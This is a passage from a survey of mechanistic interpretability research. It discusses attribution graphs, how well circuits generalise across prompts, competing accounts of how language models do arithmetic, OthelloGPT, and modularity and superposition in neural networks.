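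The last option is to judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Wu and colleagues partly defended their patching method this way, arguing that a direction which reliably predicts and controls behaviour is useful whether or not the model normally relies on it. This standard is clear and testable, but it gives different answers for different uses. Someone who wants to steer a model needs only one intervention that works. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs to know every route by which the model can produce it, because the ability will remain if any route does. An auditor needs other auditors to reach the same conclusion. Mahale's most lenient standard for this was that 80% of reasonable analyses should agree on one statement, but the figure for the best-studied circuit in the field was 41%.

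## Mechanisms for one prompt and algorithms for all inputs

All of Mahale's circuits concern one type of sentence, in which one person gives something to another. Even a circuit that every auditor accepted would leave open how GPT-2 handles other sentences. Claims about mechanisms can differ in scope, and the difference comes down to the order of "every" and "some". Let K be a class of inputs, and let E(M, x) mean that mechanism M explains the network's output on input x:

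- ∀x ∈ K ∃M E(M, x): for every input, some mechanism explains the output.
- ∃M ∀x ∈ K E(M, x): some single mechanism explains the output for every input.

If a single mechanism M covers all inputs, then every input has a mechanism, but the reverse does not hold. Everyone has a mother, for example, but no one woman is everyone's mother. The single-mechanism claim would be trivial if a long list of separate mechanisms counted as one, so M has to be much shorter than such a list. Most circuit research makes a claim in between, that one mechanism covers every input that fits a template, such as "When [name] and [name] went to the [place], [name] gave a [thing] to".

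A program with two branches shows why the order matters:

if x ≥ 0, return 2x; otherwise, return −x

Two neurons are enough to run it:

P = max(0, x), N = max(0, −x), output = 2P + N

When x = 3, P is 3, N is 0 and the output is 6. Tracing this run shows that x passes through P and that the output doubles it. The trace is correct, and any number of tests on positive inputs would confirm it, but it leaves out how the network handles negative inputs. For x = −3, the network outputs 3, whereas the rule "double the input" predicts −6 and a circuit containing only P gives 0.

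### What a graph for one prompt shows

An attribution graph is a trace of this kind for a language model, mapping the steps from one prompt to one output word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a substitute for the model's layers of neurons. It has millions of units, each meant to carry one feature, and only a small number are active at a time.

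The substitute is imperfect. For a small 18-layer model, the best version agreed with the original about the next word on only 50% of test prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the errors back in, and fix the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation at the original model's values. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the input to each unit is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones:

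contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The graph keeps the units and contributions that influence the output most.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also contains a shortcut that skips Texas. Because the graph describes the substitute, they checked it by intervening on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas units weakened the Texas units but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged.

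Ameisen and colleagues call the corrected substitute local because its errors and attention weights come from one prompt. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but departs from it further away. Fixing the attention weights also leaves out how the model computed them. On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". This is like recording the doubling in the two-branch program but not the test of whether x ≥ 0.

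Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in some contexts, and say they can't guarantee that it operates in others. They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published successful cases, so we can't infer from these examples how common a mechanism is. But in one experiment, they replaced the Texas units with the California units from the same question about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". The two prompts therefore seem to share the step from a state to its capital.

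The substitute also has connections that are the same for every prompt, which could in principle reveal general algorithms. This worked well for addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and look only at units active on at least ten of them. On ordinary text, many strong connections join units that are never active together, so they have no effect. General units can also be hard to find. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no unit active on all twelve. Larger substitutes had even narrower units, which suggests some of this narrowness comes from the tool rather than from Claude.

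### Small circuits, one prompt at a time

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoid the need for a substitute by training a five-layer model whose own neurons are easier to interpret. They trained it on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at each position keep their values.

On the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues found 11 neurons that preserve 95% of this probability when all the others are set to zero. Some respond to particular words, one responds to hunger, and others promote verbs such as "eat". Setting only these 11 to zero leaves about 20% of the original probability, so other neurons can partly support the answer. Korznikov and colleagues also searched for circuits on 15 more prompts. For 14 of these, 50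 neurons or fewer met the same 95% standard, and the median was 12.

These results support the claim that, for most prompts, some small circuit is enough. They don't show whether the circuits are instances of one mechanism for choosing the next word. To find out, a researcher could run the circuit found for the prompt about Jack on a prompt about a thirsty girl and see which additional neurons it needs.

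### When the prompt changes

Researchers have run more tests of this kind on the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that the model makes more mistakes when both names are repeated. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on such prompts, which they made by adding sentences like "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink away. The table gives the average logit difference in favour of "Mary".

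| Mentions of "Mary" | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the model on the new prompts, but this is an artefact of the ablation rather than evidence that the circuit generalises well. The circuit has a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition but none from the second "Mary", so the test replaces the information from the second "Mary" with an average. The heads then detect only that "John" is repeated, whereas in the intact model some of them respond to both names.

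Nainani and colleagues restored the missing paths by adding ten edges for each extra "Mary". The circuit then reached 77% of the model's logit difference with two mentions of "Mary" and 79% with three. A fresh search for each type of prompt found only the same 26 heads, so the list of heads has a wider scope than the original list of 110 edges. The simple algorithm, which discards the name that occurs twice, has the narrowest scope because it gives no answer when both names occur twice.

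*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) pointed out that earlier work had not distinguished sentences that begin "When Mary and John" from those that begin "When John and Mary", and found subtle differences between their circuits.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt. For each attention head, they looked for the signals that made it attend where it did. A signal is what one earlier component contributes along one direction. They removed the strongest signals until the head's attention fell below a threshold. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

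Two prompts can use the same component but reach it through different steps. In GPT-2, both groups of prompts use the same name-mover head, but it receives markedly different signals. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover attends to that mark. This cannot work when the right name comes first, so the head then relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

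The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the grouping. One language model wrote the descriptions and another judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 passed the test for a usable description. The grouping doesn't depend on these descriptions, but different circuits can still implement the same mechanism.

### Phantom specialization

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were in the training data. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, where the right answer after A B C D … A B C is D. Makou and colleagues drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. They ran an automatic circuit search three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

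The circuits differed by word-frequency band. Overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, overlap averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands, a statistically reliable gap. Rare words also produced bigger circuits in the four larger models. These results might suggest that the models process rare and common words differently.

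Three experiments count against this:

- **Transfer:** Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the added edges came from, and by 73 points on the others.
- **A shared core:** In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of what the strictly common edges lacked compared with the full circuits.
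- **Interchange interventions:** They replaced activations at the final position with those from a sequence of words in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the new activations at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both sequences came from the same band.

They call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look specialised but their differences have no matching effect on what they compute. A smaller study of whether a model chooses "is" or "are" gave similar results.

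To check that the test could detect a known difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers in which an opening symbol determines whether to copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

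This makes the transfer result convincing for edges between components. The interchange result is weaker evidence about the earlier steps, because the interchange worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer. Franco and colleagues found different signals reaching the same head. The result from Makou and colleagues does not contradict this, because they did not look for differences between positions or between features inside a component. Franco and colleagues did not run a transfer test that could show whether their two groups are interchangeable.

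Transfer tests can also be too lenient. Many studies keep every connection leaving a selected component. When Makou and colleagues did this with the strictly common edges in the largest model, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only those edges.

### Circuits that survive changes in the dataset

If a search gives a different circuit each time, researchers can look for the parts that stay the same. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a mathematical guarantee. Their method works with any search algorithm:

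1. Make many smaller datasets by deleting each example with probability p.
2. Run the search on each one.
3. Include a component if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude it if the search rejects it in more than a share τ, and otherwise abstain.

With a chosen level of confidence, every decision to include or exclude stays the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

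r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, log 0.6 / log 0.9 is about 4.8, so the guarantee covers four changes, but with p = 0.5 it covers none. A useful guarantee therefore requires a search that gives consistent results from a small fraction of the data.

Stable circuits can also work better on new inputs. On unusual images, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones while using up to 41% fewer neurons. In the circuit for "African crocodile", certification kept a neuron for teeth and removed one for birds, which was presumably there because of particular photographs.

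The guarantee concerns the search, though, and a search can make the same mistake every time. Requiring strict agreement can also remove parts that the network needs. Suppose P and Q do the same job and the search keeps each in half of its runs. The method will abstain on both, although the network needs one of them. Similarly, in the copying circuits of the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while the looser core recovered nearly all of it.

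### Telling three cases apart

When a search finds different circuits for two kinds of input, the network may contain several mechanisms, the search may be noisy, or the network may use different parts of one mechanism for each kind. Three small networks show how to distinguish these cases. The circuits in the table come from a search that removes neurons one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the output.

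| | Several mechanisms | Noisy extraction | Parts used selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 2P + N, from the two-branch program | min(1, P + Q), where P and Q both copy x (0 or 1) | A − 2B, the XOR network |
| Circuits found | P for positive inputs, N for negative ones | Sometimes P, sometimes Q | A for (1, 0); A and B for (1, 1) |
| Repeating the search on the same inputs | Same circuit | Circuit can change | Same circuit |
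| Running one circuit on the other inputs | Fails both ways | Works | Works one way: A alone gives 2 on (1, 1) |

Repeated searches and transfer tests identify noise. Overlap helps distinguish the other two cases, since P and N share no neurons, while the circuit for (1, 1) contains the circuit for (1, 0). In real models, the difference in overlap is a matter of degree, because even separate mechanisms usually share some early and late steps.

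The copying and table-lookup rules are a clear case of several mechanisms. The prompts with extra mentions of "Mary" look like selective use, because the larger circuits contain the whole original one. The frequency bands fit noisy extraction best, but in the largest model, circuits for rare words reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached only 72% on rare ones. Selective use would produce this asymmetry. However, Makou and colleagues attribute it to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and it was reversed in four of the five models on the "is" or "are" task.

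The model itself can also cause noise in the search. Several circuits may work equally well because the model has independent backup routes, or because one route contains many interchangeable connections. Makou and colleagues say their results fit both explanations, and that deciding between them would require deliberately ablating several circuits.

Whether GPT-2 uses the same mechanism for both name orders remains unsettled. One test is to take the signals from a sentence whose correct name comes second and insert them into a sentence whose correct name comes first. The name mover should then attend to the wrong name if the mechanisms differ, and to the correct name if the signals are interchangeable.

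### From tested inputs to every input

If a circuit matches the model on all of n inputs drawn at random from a class, then with 95% confidence it fails on fewer than about 3/n of the inputs in that class. Three hundred successes therefore support the claim that the circuit matches the model on roughly 99% or more of the class. This bound applies only to the class the researcher sampled. Testing 300 sentences from one template provides no evidence about a second template, and testing 300 positive numbers would never reveal the program's other branch.

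To establish a claim about every input, researchers must either check all the inputs, as Ameisen and colleagues could for sums of two numbers below 100, or reason from the parameters. Huang and colleagues recovered a bracket program that has a rule for strings of any length, but they inferred part of it from samples, so it is still a hypothesis that the program matches the model on every string. In the two-branch network, the parameters make N equal 0 whenever x ≥ 0 and P equal 0 whenever x ≤ 0, so the formulas give the output for every number without testing.

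## Clean algorithms or collections of heuristics

The two-branch network needs only two rules to cover every number. A language model might instead answer by adding up thousands of partial rules, none of which solves the task alone. Researchers disagree about whether models do this or follow something closer to a textbook algorithm, even when the task is just adding two numbers.

### Between a lookup table and a general procedure

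In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation that could take place within an hour. It looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Although nobody could store that many conversations, the example shows, as the two XOR networks did, that the same behaviour can have very different causes. *Representation in large language models* notes that some writers defend a similar view of language models.

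A lookup table for adding two numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000 entries. The method children learn at school needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. Heuristics fall between a lookup table and a general algorithm. For example, "if both numbers are odd, favour even answers" helps with a quarter of all sums but can't determine the answer by itself.

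To make the two pictures testable, let an algorithm be a procedure that computes intermediate variables, such as the carry, which later steps use, and that gives the right answer throughout a domain we can state in advance. A collection of heuristics adds up the scores that many partial rules give to each possible answer. The pictures then make different predictions:

| | Lookup table | Collection of heuristics | Algorithm |
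|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one part | One answer is lost | Answers covered by that rule become less secure | Every answer that needs the part goes wrong |
| Changing an intermediate value | There is none to change | Some scores shift | The answer changes as the next steps dictate |
| A new input | No answer | Right if enough rules happen to fit | Right anywhere in the domain |

### A bag of heuristics

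In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Using interchange interventions, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the later layers of neurons produce the answer. When they held the rest of the model's activations at their averages, this circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

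They then replaced the activation of one neuron at a time and ranked the neurons by effect. The top 200 in each layer, about 1.5%, were enough to keep the circuit's score high. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted these neurons using a list of possible rules about ranges ("the result is between 150 and 180"), remainders ("the first number is even") or digit patterns ("a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place"). If a rule covered k prompts, they took the k prompts on which a neuron was most active. For some rules, they weighted activity by how much the neuron raised the right answer's score. The neuron matched the rule if the rule covered at least 60% of these prompts. They found that 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule.

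Several partial rules can together single out one answer. Suppose four rules apply to 226 − 68, and each adds a point to every answer that meets its condition. The conditions are that the answer is between 150 and 180, is between 130 and 160, is even, and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158 gets all four points, while 148, 153 and 168 get three each.

Removing all the neurons with one label cut accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts covered by that label's rule. The drop was smaller on other prompts. We would expect a partial loss if other rules still support the answer. In a second test, removing neurons whose labels fitted a particular prompt did much more damage than removing the same number whose labels did not fit.

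These results show that the labels pick out neurons that matter for the right prompts, but not that the labels capture enough of what the neurons do to produce the answers. The 96% figure doesn't show this either, because it describes the circuit regardless of what its neurons respond to. A stricter test would replace each neuron with its labelled rule and count how many answers stay the same. The model's mistakes suggest that the rules would leave out much of what the neurons do. Prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker, so someone who knew only which rules applied could not have predicted the errors.

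### One addition, three accounts

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines nearly the same models and concludes that they do use an algorithm. It reports that the models represent a number from 0 to 99 as a kind of helix, with one part that grows steadily and four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On a circle with period *T*, the number *a* sits at an angle of 360° × *a*/*T*. The paper proposes that the models add two numbers by adding these angles, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition.

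Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence for the helix. In GPT-J, putting a number's real activations into a prompt with a different number raised the score of the corresponding answer by 8.34. Activations rebuilt from the helix, which has only nine components, raised it by 7.21. Layers 14 to 18 seem to build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, the step that would distinguish the clock from an alternative such as the pizza.

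Lindsey and colleagues give a third account, using attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the sum while another computes its last digit. The table compares the three accounts, and the rules in its first row are made up but typical.

| Account | How 36 + 59 becomes 95 |
|---|---|
| Heuristics | "The sum is odd", "the sum is between 90 and 100", "the sum is a multiple of 5" and other rules add to the scores, and 95 gets the most |
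| Angles | Period 10: 216° + 324° = 540°, the same as 180°, which is the position of 5. Period 100: 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, the position of 95 |
| Parallel pathways | "Near 36 plus near 60" gives "near 92". "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" gives "ends in 5". The closest match is 95 |

The smaller periods help to separate neighbouring numbers, as extra frequencies do in modular addition. For example, 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, but 36° apart on the circle with period 10.

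None of the three accounts includes carrying the 1. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method, including carrying the 1, but the graph for its answer showed the two pathways instead.

### Do these accounts conflict?

These accounts largely describe the same neurons at different levels. A neuron that Nikankin and colleagues would label "the sum leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5" also follows the circle with period 5. The labels describe individual neurons, the helix describes what groups of neurons read and write, and the pathways describe how those groups connect.

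Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, link heuristics to individual digits. They looked for neurons that respond to the units, tens or hundreds in sums of three-digit numbers. They then ran 347 + 231 = 578 with the units neurons set to their values from 261 + 512 = 773. If those neurons control only the last digit, the answer should change to 573. Llama 3 8B switched to the expected answer in 51% of such tests for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. Many of the neurons also looked like heuristics. One in the units group responded to even results, and one in the hundreds group responded to results from 900 to 999. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristics may be fragments of digit-by-digit circuits, though they inspected only a small sample by eye. The mechanism is also far from compact, since the groups average about 60% of the neurons in a layer.

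Some disagreement remains over whether neurons follow waves or range rules. A neuron that follows a wave with period 100 should respond to results near 65, 165 and 265, whereas one that follows a range rule for 150 to 180 should respond only to results in that range. Running the model on all three ranges would tell the two apart. The studies also differ in scope, since Nikankin and colleagues covered four operations on numbers up to 300, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's main claim concerns addition below 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tested multiplication and division, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of components. A model could therefore use a fairly clean algorithm for addition and a collection of heuristics for multiplication.

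### A sum that several tasks share

The best evidence for a reusable variable comes from questions that don't look like addition. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents months on a circle and could rotate August by half a turn.

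The evidence for this comes from moving activations between tasks. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to a question about months, and activations from the question about August made it complete an unrelated sum with 14. When the model gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, transferring its activations to the unrelated sum still produced the correct sum in 63% of trials. In those trials, the model made its mistake when converting the sum to a month, an error that a two-step algorithm easily explains.

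Only 28 neurons in one layer do most of this work. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Each belongs to a cluster with its own period, and Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* compares the arrangement to a residue number system, which stores a number as several remainders. The clusters compute in parallel:

- Period 2: 0 + 0 = 0
- Period 5: 1 + 3 = 4
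- Period 10: 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4

These remainders fit 24 and 34 as well as 14, so the model also needs the clusters with periods of 20, 50 and 100. Even with these, it cannot distinguish 14 from 114, and the transferred activations sometimes produced 114.

So the sum is a variable in an algorithm, although the model assembles it from partial results that resemble heuristics. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size to steer the answer, which suggests that the circles carry only part of the signal. They also did not study how the model converts 14 to February.

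### A carry that researchers can read but not swap

A model that adds by the school method should also represent the carry. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for this variable in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as the model wrote out additions step by step. Probes could read the carries from the activations. Dalton then swapped the supposed carry representation between problems chosen so that only one digit of the answer should change. For instance, removing the carry from the units in 27 + 38 should change the answer from 65 to 55.

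Dalton ran 64 such tests for each method. Swapping a learned part of the activations produced the predicted answer once in an early post-training version of the model and eight times in the final version. Replacing whole activations never produced it. Baeumel and colleagues had seen something similar when they gave 347 + 231 the units-digit neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 creates a carry. The model favoured 572 over 582, so the new last digit appeared without the carry.

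This is evidence against the model storing the carry in a single place and using it to compute the next column. The evidence isn't decisive because, as Dalton points out, the swaps may have targeted the wrong place or missed a carry spread over many components. The probes' success doesn't support the school method either, because a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read. The model may also rely partly on the text it has written. In the final version, blocking the model's access to its own statements about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking access to comparable random passages.

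### Rules in a board-game network

OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on random legal games of Othello, in which players capture lines of each other's discs on a 64-square board. It receives only lists of moves, yet nearly all the moves it predicts are legal. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether the model had memorised games. Its developers trained another version without a quarter of the possible games, such as all those that open with C5. This version's moves on ordinary games were still 99.98% legal, which rules out a plain lookup table of games.

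A common description of OthelloGPT, given for example in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), is that the network first computes the state of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Probes can read the state of each square, and editing the network's representation of the board changes the predicted moves to match. The board state is therefore a good candidate for an intermediate variable.

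*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examined how the network computes each step and found many local rules. One neuron follows the rule "if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". The rule applies only to those squares, and later layers correct the mistakes it makes when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player. For the second step, the post lists 1,036 arrangements of discs that make some move legal. Individual neurons in three layers detected 75% of them almost perfectly. The post's best guess is that the network has no single algorithm, though it can't rule one out.

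Readers of the post objected that a fast parallel algorithm would look much the same. Replaying a game move by move takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers, so it has to check many things at once. An ordinary program that loops over the board would also look like a mass of local checks to someone who saw only the processor's operations. One commenter proposed borrowing a test from complexity theory, where a family of circuits counts as uniform if a single short program can generate all of them. By analogy, a set of rules would count as an algorithm if a short description generates all of them.

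This seems the right test, and it makes the organisation of the rules matter more than their number. One rule generates all 1,036 arrangements: a move is legal if a straight line of the opponent's discs runs from that square to one of the player's own. If the network has a detector for every arrangement, it implements this rule in parallel. If it has detectors for only the common ones, the rule describes what the network should do more accurately than what it does. The rule about A4 is harder to fit into any such scheme, because it is sometimes wrong and depends on other rules to correct it.

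### Evidence that would decide

Performance outside the training range is informative only if we first state the algorithm's domain. A procedure whose only information about a number's size comes from circles of period 100 must fail above 99, but that doesn't make it a heuristic. Llama 3 also reads each number up to 999 as a single token, so handling longer numbers is a different task. Success outside the training range is stronger evidence than failure. For example, the small transformers that worked on longer inputs turned out to contain short programs.

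Reusing the same parts is weaker evidence of a clean algorithm than reusing a variable. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that neurons largely keep their heuristic type whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code, though less so for division. A collection of heuristics could do this too, but it less easily explains why a sum taken from a question about months and inserted into an addition prompt gives the right number.

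Errors can reveal more than correct answers, because different mechanisms produce different errors. If a model combines an estimate of the sum with the correct last digit, an estimate that is off by more than five should produce an answer that is off by exactly ten. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 89 would give 85 instead of 95. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that models look only one digit ahead to decide whether to carry. In 445 + 358, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer could be 7 or 8 depending on the units, which such a model would not use when choosing the first digit. They found that this heuristic works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for longer lists, where carrying is more complicated.

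### How long the explanation must be

A lookup table for arithmetic on two n-digit numbers needs 10²ⁿ lines, so each extra digit makes it a hundred times longer, while the school method stays the same length. An explanation made of heuristics needs one line per rule, unless a short description generates the rules. It also needs a line for every exception, and it must give the strength of each rule because the rules' scores are added together. For Llama3-8B, such an explanation could involve about 2,900 labelled neurons for each operation, with nearly 300 more still unlabelled.

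The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found allow a much shorter but incomplete account of addition. When they kept only these neurons in the layer and set the rest to zero, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. They suspect they missed some neurons with long periods. If so, a slightly longer list would cover those sums under the same description, but if the missing neurons follow unrelated rules, the account will have to include each rule separately.

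## Modular or distributed computation

Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons in one layer of Llama do most of the work of addition, and it is tempting to call them an addition module. But people who call a network modular, or deny that it is, may mean any of four things:

- Single meanings: each neuron responds to one property of the input.
- Separable directions: each feature has its own direction in the activations, and researchers can read or change it with little effect on the others.
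- Near-independence: the components form groups that affect one another only weakly.
- Localisation: a small set of components is responsible for a particular behaviour.

A network can satisfy one of these without another:

| Network | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ | Separable directions: (h₁ + h₂)/2 is x₁, and (h₁ − h₂)/2 is x₂ | Single meanings: both neurons respond to both inputs |
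| Two such pairs side by side, with separate inputs and outputs | Near-independence: the pairs never interact | Single meanings, as before |
| The XOR network, A − 2B | Localisation: removing B changes only the answer for (1, 1) | Near-independence: A and B share their inputs and their output |
| 1,000 neurons that each copy one input, and an output that adds them up | Single meanings | Localisation: every neuron contributes equally to the sum |

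The result for the 28 neurons is a case of localisation. It leaves open whether they work independently of the rest of the layer.

### Rooms in a building

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave near-independence an exact form. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large values of rᵢⱼ form square blocks, one for each room, and every value outside the blocks is at most some small number ε. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. It has two properties:

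- In the short run, each room behaves almost independently. After a few hours its cubicles have nearly the same temperature, whatever is happening elsewhere.
- In the long run, each room depends on the others only in aggregate. To predict how the building evens out over several days, one thermometer per room is enough.

That single thermometer is what makes modules useful in an explanation, because someone studying one room can ignore the details of all the others.

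A single pass through a feedforward network has no long-run behavior, but we can still look for groups of neurons that are weakly connected to one another or that influence one another only through a few summary values. The addition neurons may be a group of the second kind, since when researchers moved the sum to another prompt, later layers still used it correctly.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were extremely rare among all conceivable systems but common in nature. He noted that consumption is an exception to near decomposability within economies, because it is strongly linked to most other parts. A transformer's residual stream is a similar exception, because every layer reads from it and adds to it.

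### Patterns instead of places

The opposing picture comes from the parallel distributed processing movement of the 1980s. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) described networks in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Neuroscientists call a similar scheme in brains population coding. If such a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it will also predict that gorillas like them, because the patterns for the two animals overlap. Each connection helps to store many memories, so no single place holds a particular memory. Hinton and his colleagues also warned that if a network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of influences among its units, someone who set every connection by hand may only think they understand it.

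Hinton and colleagues still allowed for modules. In their example, one group of units represents who does the liking and another represents what is liked. Within each group, the representation is distributed. They called this arrangement "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

Olah points out that distributed representations can also have separable directions. In the vector for a word, one direction might represent singular or plural, another gender and a third size, even if no neuron matches any of them.

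### Three features in two neurons

Superposition goes further, because there are more features than neurons and their directions have to overlap. Suppose two neurons represent three features, with directions 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If feature i has strength xᵢ, the activations are h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃. To read feature 1, a later neuron computes

d₁ · h = x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

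The two terms of −½ are interference from the other features. ReLU removes it when only one feature is present:

| Features present | Readings of 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features occur in the same input, the readings are too weak, and when all three do, the information is lost. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in only 0.03% of them, so the network can represent a third feature with few errors. If each occurs in half of all inputs, the readings are wrong half the time.

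Neurons are a poor unit of analysis here. Setting the first neuron to zero erases feature 1 and weakens the other two to ¾. Setting the second to zero leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable. From these results alone, it would be hard to say what either neuron does. But if we know the three directions, we can calculate everything about this network, including the interference. Superposition makes the right units harder to find, but it doesn't show that there are none.

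### Early measurements: clusters and masks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in the weights alone. They treated each neuron as a point and each weight's absolute value as the strength of a link, then used an algorithm to divide the points into 12 clusters X₁ to X₁₂. They scored the division by

n-cut = Σᵢ (weight leaving Xᵢ) / (total weight attached to Xᵢ)

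Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the share of a cluster's weight that leads outside it. As a control, they shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the procedure. These are the shares for networks with four hidden layers that classified handwritten digits:

| Training | Trained network | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 85% |
| With 90% of weights pruned away | 74% | 77% |
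| Pruned, with dropout | 70% | 77% |

Each of these trained networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled versions. But at least 70% of the weight left the clusters, so none was nearly as modular as Simon's building. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Among other designs, six large image classifiers were all more clustered than nearly all their shuffled versions, but most small convolutional networks were not.

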